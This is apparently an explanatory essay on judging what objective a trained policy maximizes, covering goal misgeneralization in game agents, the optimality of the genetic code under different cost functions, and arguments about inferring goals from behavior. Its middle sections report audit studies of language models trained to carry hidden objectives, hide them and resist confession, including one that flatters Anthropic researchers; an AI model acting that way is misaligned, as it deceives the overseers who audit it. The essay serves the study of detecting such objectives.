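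The number of such levels that training needs varies from game to game. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level, and the trained policy went for coins anywhere in a level. But in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position across quite a large region before the policy stopped using location as a shortcut. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three similar games. Standard training kept producing the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in two of the games and about 1% in the third.

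So a policy may not have learned the intended goal even if its training data included some distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success with an adversary that keeps picking levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the policy pursues the proxy, most of those levels are distinguishing. The strongest version, which used the exact best possible return, was robust even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. An observer could search in much the same way for situations where two guesses about the policy's goal disagree.

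Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm to produce the guesses. It compared unrewarded images from 50 new levels with the situations rewarded in training, then proposed two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could pick the intended one by looking at an example image for each. After more training on the chosen reward, the policy got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A policy that maximized the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary to the researchers' company, which makes the result hard for others to check.

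Brown and Young ran the most extensive tests of policies on separating situations. For their main analysis, they trained 108 networks and put each one in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects. They then gave each object a single score that best fitted the network's choices on three quarters of the pairs. On the remaining pairs, these scores predicted with 89.73% accuracy which object the network would reach more often. The accuracy on new pairs is the important number because scores can always be made to look good on the choices they were fitted to.

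They also found that shape usually influenced the networks' choices more than color did. Langosco and colleagues had seen the opposite in one of their mazes. When a policy trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. So a correct guess about what one network is after may well not hold for another.

### A language model with a hidden objective

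Language models can have much less obvious objectives than going right. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a secret objective and challenged teams of auditors to find it. According to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), Marks's team gave the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they rate recipes more highly for including chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. The team then trained the model to hide these beliefs. Its objective was to satisfy the imaginary preferences.

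*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Kocher and colleagues add that tens of hours of researchers' work were not enough for every team. The study also introduced a technique, since adopted in later audits, of making the model write the user's next message instead of an answer. A model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

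The model's habits rank very differently on the hidden score and on a score for quality. If the reference is the model before this training, and one in 1,000 of its tomato soup recipes contains chocolate, such a recipe is 10 bits into the tail on a score that rewards chocolate. A cook would probably rank the same recipe near the bottom for quality. If 90% of the reference recipes are at least as good, it is 0.15 bits into the tail on the quality score.

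Other habits are harmless and therefore harder to notice. Two of the imaginary preferences are for giving countries' populations and elements' atomic numbers in brackets. An answer about copper mining in Chile that did both would look a little fussy but might still be of average quality, which is 1 bit on a quality score. If each habit appears independently in one in 100 reference answers, both appear in only one in 10,000, so the same answer would get 13.3 bits on a score that counts the two habits.

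A guess can also be right but too narrow. Scoring by "the model likes chocolate" puts the model's actions far in the tail on recipes and nowhere else. The broader guess "the model does whatever it believes reward models like" also covers the populations and the atomic numbers, but to score actions with it, the observer has to know what the model believes.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, measured how visible such habits are. They took an open copy of the hidden-objective model, built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and had an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B review its answers. The reviewer, which had not been told the hidden score, flagged 46.1% of the answers that fitted one of the imaginary preferences and 1.7% of the others, so it missed more than half of the telltale answers. When the researchers asked the hidden-objective model to review its own answers, it did not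 admit to any of these habits.

They then trained an extra set of weights that is off while the model answers and on while it reviews the answer. With these weights on, the model flagged 96.6% of the telltale answers and 4.7% of the others. Its reviews often named the imaginary preference behind an answer, although the extra weights were never trained on examples involving those preferences. In effect, a modified copy of the policy guessed what the policy was after. The result calls for some caution because the researchers trained each version only once and reported the best of a few review prompts.

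### Finding a guess in 2026

Kocher and colleagues looked for clues by comparing a trained model with the model it started from. They gave both models the same ordinary web text, typically the first 30 tokens of 1,000 passages. At each position, they listed the 100 possible next tokens whose scores training raised the most, then counted which tokens were listed most often. On the open copy of the hidden-objective model, the most frequent tokens were related to at least a third of the 52 imaginary preferences. They included "chocolate", several chemical elements and the programming language Kotlin. Variants of "AI" also ranked near the top, which hints at the theme linking the preferences.

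A token is still only a clue to what a model prefers. "Chocolate" could point to a model that recommends chocolate or to one that warns against it, and Kocher and colleagues could match tokens to preferences because the full list was already public. The choice of text also mattered. One preference concerns color words in Spanish answers, and these words turned up only when the models read Spanish or multilingual text. The rule about separating situations therefore applies to token scores as well as behavior.

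Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing methods on a larger scale. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and trained them not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses at its hidden behavior. The scoring was generous, since an attempt counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool. With that tool, a helper model wrote many openings for raw text, and the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format. The tools hardly helped on models that had learned their behavior from sample conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. The success rate on those models averaged 22.2% across tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.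 Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even these models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behavior arises less directly.

Some of the behaviors that are hardest to find appear only in certain situations. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this through ordinary chat. When the investigator could sample many messages that the model wrote in the user's role, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

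### Two errors from a wrong guess

An observer who guesses wrong can miss a policy that maximizes something else. In CoinRun, a skilled policy looked almost random when scored on "reach the coin". One of the audited models expressed skepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In one version of that model, the investigator identified the behavior through ordinary chat in 1 of 16 attempts.

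A wrong guess can also credit a policy with a goal that merely correlates with its real one. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy in mazes where it earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one, so a policy that collected every key did well. An observer would naturally have guessed that it was trying to open chests. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the policy went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

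Sheshadri and colleagues saw the same kind of mistake in their audits. One model became drastically peppier as a conversation went on. The investigator had summaries that described this directly, but it mistook the enthusiasm for sycophancy, a tendency to please the user. False confessions also misled the investigator. When the researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, the model often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%.

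The likely error depends on how closely the guess tracks the real objective. In the earlier model of two normally distributed scores, the best of 1,000 actions gets only about 2 bits when the guess has a correlation of 0.2 with the real objective, and the observer will probably conclude that the policy isn't maximizing. With a correlation of 0.9, the same action gets about 9 bits, which looks like confirmation.

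If an action ranks low under a guess, that is evidence against that guess only. The observer can try other guesses, but each one adds another chance of a lucky match, and a score invented after seeing the action can put any action first. If the action ranks high, it is more useful to look for situations where the guess and its closest rivals predict different actions. For the peppy model, one such situation is a user asking for a dry tone. A policy that aims to please should then become less peppy, while one that simply gets peppier should keep doing so.

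## How the genetic code's rank changes with the cost function

The genetic code is the best-documented example of how much a rank can depend on the score when everything else stays fixed. Since 1991, researchers have compared it with random alternatives under dozens of scores, and it has ranked anywhere from well below average to about the top two in a billion.

Cells build proteins by reading genes three bases at a time. The four bases form 64 possible triplets, called *codons*. The genetic code assigns each codon to one of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, or to a stop signal. Nearly all living things use the same code. Most amino acids have several codons, and codons that differ by one base often stand for similar amino acids, so a cell that misreads one base may still make a working protein. Biologists have long suspected that natural selection favored the code for this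 reason.

### Random codes and the cost of an error

To test the idea, Haig and Hurst (1991), in *A Quantitative Measure of Error Minimization in the Genetic Code*, built a reference distribution of codes by shuffling the 20 amino acids among the natural code's 20 groups of codons, leaving the stop codons in place. This gives 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, equally likely codes, so no code can get more than about 61 bits.

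The score is the expected damage from errors, with less damage ranking higher. Later studies write this cost as

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{c} f(c) \sum_{c'} p(c' \mid c)\; d\big(a(c),\, a(c')\big)$$

where $a(c)$ is the amino acid that codon $c$ stands for, $d$ is the harm done by replacing one amino acid with another, $p(c' \mid c)$ is the relative chance of misreading $c$ as $c'$, and $f(c)$ is the weight given to codon $c$. Haig and Hurst gave all codons and all single-base errors equal weight and ignored changes to or from a stop codon. For $d$ they took the squared difference in some property of the two amino acids.

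The choice of amino acid property can change which error counts as mildest, even for a single codon. UUU stands for phenylalanine, and an error in its second base can produce serine, tyrosine or cysteine. On *polar requirement*, a measure of how an amino acid interacts with water, the squared difference from phenylalanine is 6.25 for serine, 0.16 for tyrosine and 0.04 for cysteine, so cysteine is the mildest replacement. On molecular volume, the squared differences are 10,000 for serine, 16 for tyrosine and 5,929 for cysteine, so tyrosine is the mildest and cysteine is much worse.

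### Four properties of amino acids

Haig and Hurst scored the natural code and 10,000 random ones on four amino acid properties. Only 2 random codes had a lower cost than the natural code on polar requirement, and 89 did on *hydropathy*, another measure of how strongly an amino acid avoids water. About 3,000 had a lower cost on molecular volume, and 9,281 did on isoelectric point, which reflects electric charge. The natural code therefore gets about 12 bits on polar requirement and 0.1 bits on isoelectric point.

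Polar requirement and hydropathy are supposed to measure roughly the same thing, yet the code's ranks on them are more than 5 bits apart. The disagreement is sharpest for errors in the second base, where 22% of random codes do better than the real code on polar requirement and 91% do better on hydropathy. Haig and Hurst attribute this to the amino acid tyrosine, which is fairly water-avoiding on the polar requirement scale and fairly water-loving on the hydropathy scale. The hydropathy scale already includes an adjustment to tyrosine's value based on judgment, and without it the two scales would probably disagree even more.

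### Which errors count most

Freeland and Hurst (1998), in *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million*, kept polar requirement, because it had given the strongest result of the four, and changed the error probabilities. With equal probabilities, 114 of a million random codes beat the natural one. This is compatible with the earlier 2 in 10,000, since a count of two is a very rough estimate. (Their text misquotes the earlier share as 0.00002, but their table has the correct 0.0002.)

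They then weighted errors by how often cells seem to make them when translating genes into proteins. Errors in the third base got the most weight and errors in the second base the least. In the first two bases, *transitions*, which swap chemically similar bases (A with G, or C with U), got more weight than other errors. With these weights, only one of a million random codes did better than the natural code, with a cost of 2.61 against 2.63.

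The new weights also reordered the other codes. Freeland and Hurst retested the first 15 random codes that had beaten the natural code under equal weights. Once transitions counted at least three times as much as other errors, only one of the 15 still beat the natural code. That code did much worse under the full translation weights, where 872 of a million random codes beat it.

The evidence for the weights is limited, as Freeland and Hurst caution. In a review printed with *Evolution of the genetic code* (Novozhilov, Wolf and Koonin, 2007), David Ardell adds that the experiments behind the weights mostly concern a single codon, UUU, and that two of the main sources disagree about where transitions are more common. So 7 of the code's 20 bits under this scoring function depend on error rates that nobody had measured well.

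Geyer and Madany Mamlouk (2018), in *On the efficiency of the genetic code after frameshift mutations*, scored codes on how well they withstand errors that shift the reading of a gene by a base or two, which make the cell misread the codons that follow. The natural code also did well on this score against a million random codes. Robustness to these shifts appeared to be independent of robustness to single-base errors.

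### Protein stability and amino-acid frequencies

The remaining part of the formula is the weight on each codon. In *Optimality of the genetic code with respect to protein stability*, Gilis, Massar and colleagues (2001) argued that errors affecting common amino acids should count for more, because cells make more of them. They also replaced the single property with a computed cost. They simulated mutating every amino acid in 141 known protein structures into each of the other 19 and estimated how much each change affected the folding energy. This cost captures roles that polarity misses, such as cysteine's role in forming bonds that hold a protein together.

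The three studies in the table all shuffle amino acids among the same 20 groups, so only the cost function changes. "Translation weights" are Freeland and Hurst's error probabilities.

| Cost function | Random codes that do better | Bits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isoelectric point, equal errors | 93% | 0.1 | Haig and Hurst |
| Molecular volume, equal errors | 30% | 1.7 | Haig and Hurst |
| Hydropathy, equal errors | 0.89% | 6.8 | Haig and Hurst |
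| Polar requirement, equal errors | 114 in a million | 13.1 | Freeland and Hurst |
| Protein stability, translation weights | 2.3 in a million | 18.7 | Gilis and colleagues |
| Exposure to water in folded proteins, translation weights | 1.7 in a million | 19.2 | Gilis and colleagues |
| Polar requirement, translation weights | 1 in a million | 19.9 | Freeland and Hurst |
| Protein stability, translation weights and amino-acid frequencies | 2 in a billion | 28.9 | Gilis and colleagues |

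Freeland and Hurst found one better code in their sample, but by chance they could easily have found none or four. Gilis and colleagues repeated that calculation with a billion random codes and got 0.98 in a million, so the famous figure of one in a million holds up. Their own estimate of two in a billion has the same weakness as Freeland and Hurst's original result, because it rests on only about two codes.

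The genetic code's rank also depends on the reference distribution. Free shuffling can give a rare amino acid six codons and a common one just a single codon, which scores badly under the frequency weights. When Gilis and colleagues allowed only random codes that keep each amino acid's number of codons, the share that did better than the genetic code rose to 1.3 in a million, making its score more than 9 bits less rare.

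### Costs that already contain the code

A score can also favor the genetic code because it is based on data that the code helped shape. Biologists often compare proteins using *substitution matrices* such as PAM and BLOSUM, which are based on how often one amino acid has replaced another in related proteins. Replacements are common between amino acids that do similar jobs, but also between those that a single base change can turn into each other. A score based on these matrices therefore treats single-base replacements as less harmful partly because the code makes them more common, and this improves the code's score.

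In an extreme case, Gilis and colleagues derived one of their cost functions directly from the natural code's own layout. Using that function and including amino-acid frequencies, they put the share of random codes that beat the natural code at 5 in 10¹⁷, or 54 bits. This must be an extrapolation, because a sample of a billion codes couldn't measure so small a share. The figure isn't evidence of selection, since a random code would also rank very high on a cost function taken from its own layout. As they note, one can always construct a cost function that the natural code seems to minimize.

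Real cases are harder to recognize because a circular cost doesn't have to produce a suspiciously high rank. With translation weights, the natural code ranked at 3.8 in a million on a PAM matrix built from distantly related proteins, where the code's influence should be weaker. That is slightly worse than its rank on protein stability, which doesn't use substitution records. Novozhilov and colleagues still rejected this matrix along with the ordinary ones, because its results were very similar to those of the ordinary matrices. They judged it by how it was made, which seems right.

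Weighting by amino-acid frequency may also be circular. Leucine, the most common amino acid in proteins, has six codons. If it is common because random mutations often produce one of those codons, the weights come partly from the code. It could instead be common because cells need a lot of it for chemical reasons, in which case the weighting would not be circular. Gilis and colleagues discuss both explanations.

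Novozhilov and colleagues also searched for the replacement costs that make the natural code look best. Without restrictions the search is useless, because setting every cost to zero makes all codes tie. So they kept each amino acid's average replacement cost the same and capped the individual costs. Starting from costs based on protein stability, the fitting moved the natural code from 5.7 to 8.6 standard deviations better than the average random code. Only 75 of the 190 pairs of amino acids are one base apart in the natural code, so the costs of the other 115 pairs can rise without worsening its score. Most random codes put some of those 115 pairs one base apart, so the same increases can worsen their scores.

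The natural code's distance from the average in standard deviations is a poor guide to its rank. Novozhilov and colleagues compared five sets of replacement costs under nine weighting schemes, but mostly reported these distances. At 5.7 standard deviations, a normal distribution would imply about 7 better codes in a billion, but they found 1.6 in a million, over 200 times as many. In Haig and Hurst's original test, a normal distribution instead overestimates the share of better codes. The natural code was 2.8 standard deviations better than average on polar requirement, which would imply that 1 code in 380 is better, while the larger sample gives about 1 in 8,800.

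### Better codes that a search can find

If the natural code ranks one in a million among 2.4 × 10¹⁸ codes, more than two trillion codes are better. Novozhilov and colleagues checked how hard these are to reach. They started from a given code, tried 91 possible swaps between groups of codons, made the best one, and repeated this until no swap helped. About 4 in a million of their random codes, which keep each amino acid's number of codons, scored better than the natural code on polar requirement with translation weights.

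The search made 81% of random codes better than the natural code. A typical random code needed about eight swaps to match the natural code, which required scoring roughly 700 candidates. Random sampling would need about 250,000 draws to find one code as good. The natural code could still be improved through nine swaps, but half of the random codes ended up better than this improved version. One obvious flaw in the natural code is the position of arginine, whose codons are a single base change away from those of several very different amino acids.

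Wnętrzak, Błażej and colleagues (2018), in *The optimality of the standard genetic code*, dropped random codes altogether and searched for the best and worst codes. To avoid picking a convenient property, they started from a published grouping of more than 500 measures of amino acids into eight clusters and used one representative of each. With the codon groups fixed, the natural code's costs were 1.2 to 1.8 times the lowest that the search found. On hydrophobicity, it was 16% of the way from the best code to the worst. On a measure of protein shape it was 43% of the way, and on one labeled "electric properties" 57%. (The label is doubtful. In the paper's own data, the uncharged amino acid proline is the extreme case on this measure, and the charged ones are unremarkable.)

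The search for codes that do well on all eight measures at once produced 14,000 candidates, 25 of which beat the natural code on every measure. Because the candidates came from a search rather than random draws, that share doesn't give the natural code's position in the tail. Most of the candidates beat the natural code on only two to five measures, so the natural code is a reasonable compromise, though well short of the best.

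The codes that score best on these measures may also work badly in a living cell. When Wnętrzak and colleagues let the search change the groups of codons as well, they found one code that beat the natural code on all eight measures. It gives 16 codons each to serine and threonine, whose properties are close to average, and only one to leucine. Errors do little damage when so many codons stand for these two amino acids, but cells also need proteins made from varied amino acids, and the eight measures don't account for that need.

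Adding that requirement changes the result. In *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand*, Seo, Tlusty and Jo (2026) scored codes on both error cost and how well their codons match the amino-acid composition found in nature. They found that the natural code is near an optimum on this score, so the distance to the optimum depends on the score, just as the rank does. The leucine problem also applies to their result, because the code may have shaped the composition it has to match.

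### From codes to policies

An evaluator trained to treat a policy's own answers as good examples would be circular in the same way as a substitution matrix. It would tend to rank the policy highly whatever the policy's objective.

The search results also show that a high rank need not mean a policy optimizes hard. A simple search reached eighteen bits, which sounds like intense optimization, after scoring only about 700 codes. A policy that improves its answer step by step, instead of drawing at random, can get far into the tail with little effort. It can also stop there when better options are only a few changes away, as the genetic code apparently did. Before calling a policy a maximizer, an observer would want to search for better actions as well as count how many reference actions it beats.

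The comparison between the code and a policy doesn't extend to explaining the rank. Haig and Hurst point out that their random codes don't imitate evolution. These codes are only a baseline, whereas a policy's reference distribution can be the model that training started from. Several histories could also have produced the same low error cost. New amino acids may have taken over codons from the amino acids that cells made them from, which tend to be chemically similar. In that case some of the robustness is a by-product, much as good programming habits can earn reward without being aimed at it. Novozhilov and colleagues cite work showing that this history can't account for all of the robustness, but the dispute continues.

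Biologists can't find out which cost function is the right one by watching the code evolve again. The code is a single outcome, and apart from minor variants it has probably been frozen since early in the history of life, because almost any change would now damage thousands of proteins at once. Testing it against more cost functions mostly adds chances of a lucky match. The researchers who studied CoinRun, by contrast, could move the coin and see where the policy went.

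## Whether a tail test presupposes the objective

A cost function derived from the genetic code's own layout puts the code 54 bits into the tail, but this is no evidence that selection shaped the code. An observer can likewise put any policy far into the tail by deriving the scoring function from the policy itself. This is the main support for the claim that nobody can test for maximization without knowing what the policy maximizes.

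1. An action has a tail position only relative to a score.
2. An ordinary position on one score doesn't rule out that the policy maximizes another.
3. For any action, some score makes it extreme.
4. So a tail test tells us nothing about maximization unless the observer has independent grounds for choosing the score.

The first premise is true by definition, since "at least as high" means nothing without a ranking. But it applies only to tail tests. An observer could instead check whether a policy's choices are consistent with one another, which doesn't require starting with a score.

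The second premise is also true. The CoinRun policy looked almost random on "reach the coin" but was very good at going right. Still, an ordinary position on one score is evidence against maximizing any *similar* score. In the earlier model of two normally distributed scores, suppose the policy keeps the best of 1,000 actions on a score the observer doesn't know. If that score has a correlation of 0.9 with the observer's, fewer than one in 100,000 of the chosen actions will land at 2 bits or less on the observer's score. If the correlation is 0.5, about one in seven will. So a 2-bit result nearly rules out maximizing a score closely correlated with the observer's, but is only weak evidence against maximizing a less correlated one.

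### A score made to fit the action

The third premise has a very short proof. Take the observed action $a$ and give it a score of 1, and give every other action 0:

$$s_a(a') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a' = a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On a one-action score made for $a$, only $a$ scores as high as $a$, so its tail probability equals its reference probability. Suppose the reference model writes a 200-token answer whose tokens average one bit each. The answer has probability $2^{-200}$, so it sits 200 bits into the tail on its one-action score, even though the model drew it at random. Any other answer with the same probability would also reach 200 bits on a score made for it.

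The reference actions that score at least as well as $a$ always include $a$ itself, so no score can put $a$ further into the tail than $-\log_2 p(a)$ bits, where $p(a)$ is the probability that the reference model picks $a$. The premise that some score can make any action extreme is therefore slightly too strong. If the reference model answers "yes" half the time, no score can put "yes" more than 1 bit out, and none of the sixteen equally likely patches can be more than 4 bits out. This limit matters little for long answers from language models, because almost any such answer is rare enough that some score can still put it far into the tail.

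In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines someone flipping a coin 30 times and getting a random-looking string. He asks how we know that no mind wanted exactly that string. The string had about a one in a billion chance of coming up, so a mind that wanted it would get credit for 30 bits of optimization.

Yudkowsky replies that a hypothesis about what a mind wants, and how powerful it is, should shorten the total description of what we observe. It doesn't do this for the random-looking string, because listing the flips takes 30 bits and so does stating which string the mind wanted. For thirty heads in a row, the goal has a short description, "heads every time". But Yudkowsky adds that we need not say a coin *wants* to land heads if we can just say that it always does. He thinks talk of goals is worth the added description length when we can predict a narrow final outcome but not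 the steps that lead to it. For example, a weak player can predict that a strong chess program will win without being able to predict its moves.

### The best of 1,000 irrelevant scores

An observer can also get an extreme result by accident, without building a score around the action. Take one randomly drawn action and 1,000 scores, each of which ranks the possible actions in an independent random order. The action is equally likely to land anywhere in each ranking, so each score has a one in 1,024 chance of giving it at least 10 bits. The chance that at least one of them does is

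$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{1000} \approx 62\%$$

| Scores tried | Average of the best result, in bits | Chance of at least 10 bits | Chance of at least 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 4.2 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 10.8 | 62% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 20.8 | over 99.9% | 61% |

Doubling the number of scores applied to one action adds about one bit to its best result. The same arithmetic applies to the winner of best-of-1,000, where there are many actions and one score.

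Real scores overlap, which reduces the effect. A thousand ways of measuring the length of a patch amount to little more than one score. But even a few distinct scores make a patch more likely to come first on at least one. In the table of sixteen patches, the reward model, the reviewer and the line count each rank a different patch first, so a random patch has a 3 in 16 chance (19%) of coming first on at least one of them. F's first place on the reward model is less impressive if a first place in either of the other columns would have struck the observer just as much.

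### Shah's argument about utility functions

The one-action score concerns a single choice. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point about behavior as a whole. He was answering Yudkowsky's argument that a sufficiently optimized agent will appear *coherent*, meaning that its choices fit the rules of probability and decision theory. A coherent agent acts as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) describes Shah's objection that we can rationalize any behavior as maximizing expected utility.

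AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the objection with a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its utility function could return 1 whenever it does what it in fact does in each situation. The creature would then be a perfect maximizer, so we can't infer anything about how something behaves from the fact that it maximizes *some* utility function.

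Shah's critics mostly don't dispute the logic. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. In the 2019 post, the author also found Shah broadly correct, but later came to doubt the post's definitions.

One reply is to restrict what a utility function can depend on. Someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple ends up with the same fruit and three pennies fewer. If utility depends only on fruit and money, and more money is better, no utility function makes these trades a good idea. But if utility can depend on the whole history, a taste for trading in circles would fully explain them.

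The same restriction also guards against the one-action score. Suppose an observer allows only scores that depend on whether a patch fixes the bug. All working patches then tie, which limits their bits just as a pass mark does, so these scores can't make every action extreme. But the restriction may exclude the policy's real objective. The objective of the model that put chocolate in recipes depended on what its answers contained, and a score for whether the recipe works would miss that.

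Another reply is that developers often grade AI systems on results, and a policy that goes round in circles for its own sake will get poor grades. This seems a good reason to expect trained systems to care about outcomes. But it depends on facts about how people build AI systems, and Shah claimed only that the coherence theorems don't establish goal-directedness by themselves. AI Impacts accepts Shah's claim in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, arguing that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence because some utility function could rate that history above all others.

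A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows how easily a tail test can become circular. A ball rolling down a hill ends up in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one. We could infer a utility function from these frequencies, but the commenter concedes that using it to measure the ball's optimization power "gets a bit circular". If the reference distribution makes the three holes equally likely, the ball averages about 1.2 bits on this measure, compared with 0.7 for the reference. Any policy that favors some actions over others would also score higher than a uniform reference if we inferred the utility function from the policy's own frequencies.

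### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity doesn't solve the closely related problem of working out what people want from what they do. Their argument is relevant here because a natural response is to insist on simple utility functions. They split a person's behavior into a *reward function*, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases.

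Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even so, any reward function fits the behavior, because the planner might ignore the reward and produce that behavior anyway. They then ask whether preferring the simplest pair of planner and reward would help, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair.

It doesn't help much, because some absurd pairs are very short. Let $R_\pi$ be the reward function that gives 1 to the action the policy takes in each situation and 0 to all others. This is the one-action score applied to every situation. The table shows the three pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, and adds how far into the tail the 200-token answer would fall under each reward.

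| Planner | Reward | Bits for the observed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed behavior whatever the reward | 0 for every action | 0 |
| Picks the action with the highest reward | $R_\pi$ | 200 |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | $-R_\pi$ | 0 |

If a planner and reward fit the behavior, applying the planner to the reward generates the policy, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. Each of the three degenerate pairs adds only a few instructions to that program, so all three are within a small constant of the shortest possible length.

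A related trick works on sensible pairs. If a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ fit the behavior, so do the reward $-R$ and a planner that flips the sign of its reward before doing what $p$ does. The new pair's description is barely longer than the old one's, so behavior and simplicity alone are not enough to tell someone who pursues a goal fairly well from someone who wants the exact opposite and consistently acts against it.

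Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would find reasonable is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. Such a pair has to specify the exact strength of every bias and explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring what people want from their behavior.

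Critics reply that this shows only that the reasonable pair is long. The shortest program for a person's behavior must be long too, and it may well work by running something like the reasonable pair. In that case $R_\pi$ would be slightly longer than the reasonable pair, because its program would have to contain that pair. The critics also worry that the same argument would rule out using simplicity in physics. A physicist could replace the laws of nature with the single law that everything happens as it did, which is nearly as short as the shortest program for the whole record of events, yet few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

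The reply seems strong against the conjecture, but it doesn't resolve the sign flip. The sign flip's importance depends on the size of that "small constant". If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, a difference of 10 bits favors the shorter pair by about 1,000 to 1, which most people would consider decisive. A difference of 1 bit favors it by only 2 to 1, which isn't enough to choose between them. Watching the person for longer can't help, because both pairs predict the same behavior. The difference also depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair can be written in a single character. They leave open what makes a language fair.

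The ambiguity is harmless if the aim is only to predict behavior. A follow-up post, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, distinguishes that aim, which it associates with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, from finding out what someone prefers in order to satisfy it. For the second aim, confusing $R$ with $-R$ would be about the worst mistake possible.

People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and which nobody could have learned from observation alone. A tail test makes one such assumption. It measures whether the policy picks high-scoring actions, so it fixes the planner and leaves only the reward open. This rules out the first and third rows of the table, where the observed answer gets 0 bits, but not the second, where it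 gets as many bits as any score can give.

### From the premises to the conclusion

Every rare action is extreme on some score, so the existence of such a score is no evidence of maximization. Finding an action extreme on a *particular* score can still be evidence, depending on how the observer obtained the score, so the argument's conclusion that it is no evidence doesn't follow.

Suppose an observer lists $N$ scores before seeing any actions. On any one of them, a random draw from the reference distribution gets $b$ bits or more with probability at most $2^{-b}$. The probability that it does so on at least one of them is at most

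$$N \times 2^{-b}$$

however the scores are related. With 1,000 scores and a 20-bit result, this comes to about one in 1,000. The observer had no idea which score the policy might be pursuing, and this ignorance cost only about 10 bits. A 200-token answer leaves plenty of room for that. The choice among sixteen patches, with its maximum of 4 bits, doesn't.

A defender of the argument could say that a list made in advance counts as independent grounds. That makes the conclusion true, but the defender then gives up the stronger claim that the observer must *know* the objective, because an observer with 1,000 guesses, at least 999 of them wrong, doesn't know it.

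The list can be infinite if the observer fixes a penalty in bits for each score in advance, and the sum of $2^{-\text{penalty}}$ over all the scores is at most 1. The probability that a random action beats the penalty by $b$ bits on at least one score is then at most $2^{-b}$. There are about $2^{200}$ answers like the 200-token one, each with its own one-action score. Those scores can't all have penalties much below 200 bits, so for a typical answer the penalty cancels the apparent achievement.

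A third remedy is to choose the score on some situations and test it on others. *Measuring Optimization Power* likewise requires the preferences that an observer infers from part of the evidence to predict the rest. The observer can choose the score in any way, even by trying thousands, because luck in the choice doesn't carry over to new situations. A policy that acts at random will average 1.4 bits in new situations, and it will average 4 bits or more over ten of them only about once in 28,000 tries. (Adding up the ten results to get 40 bits, a probability of one in a trillion, would greatly overstate the evidence, since the bits that a random policy gets by luck add up too.) A one-action score made for an old answer gives every new answer a 0, so they all tie at 0 bits.

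Brown and Young used this remedy when they tested their fitted scores on new pairs of objects. The test did not require anyone to know the networks' objective in advance.

But testing a policy in new situations doesn't expose every empty score. An observer who has a copy of a deterministic policy can assign a score of 1 to whatever the copy does. The policy will then get the highest possible rank in every new situation, as Shah's argument implies.

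Such a score can also have a short description. Suppose a language model takes its random numbers from a generator that starts from the seed 17, so that the same prompt always produces the same answer. "Matches what the reference model writes with seed 17" is a short description for anyone who already has the reference model. Each new 200-token answer gets 200 bits under this score, far more than the number of bits needed to describe the score. The test correctly shows that these answers are not independent random draws, but matching seed 17 is not the model's goal. An observer who has ruled out chance must still decide which kinds of score could be a policy's goal, and neither the number of bits nor the length of the score's description settles that.

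## Searching for the objective and paying for the search

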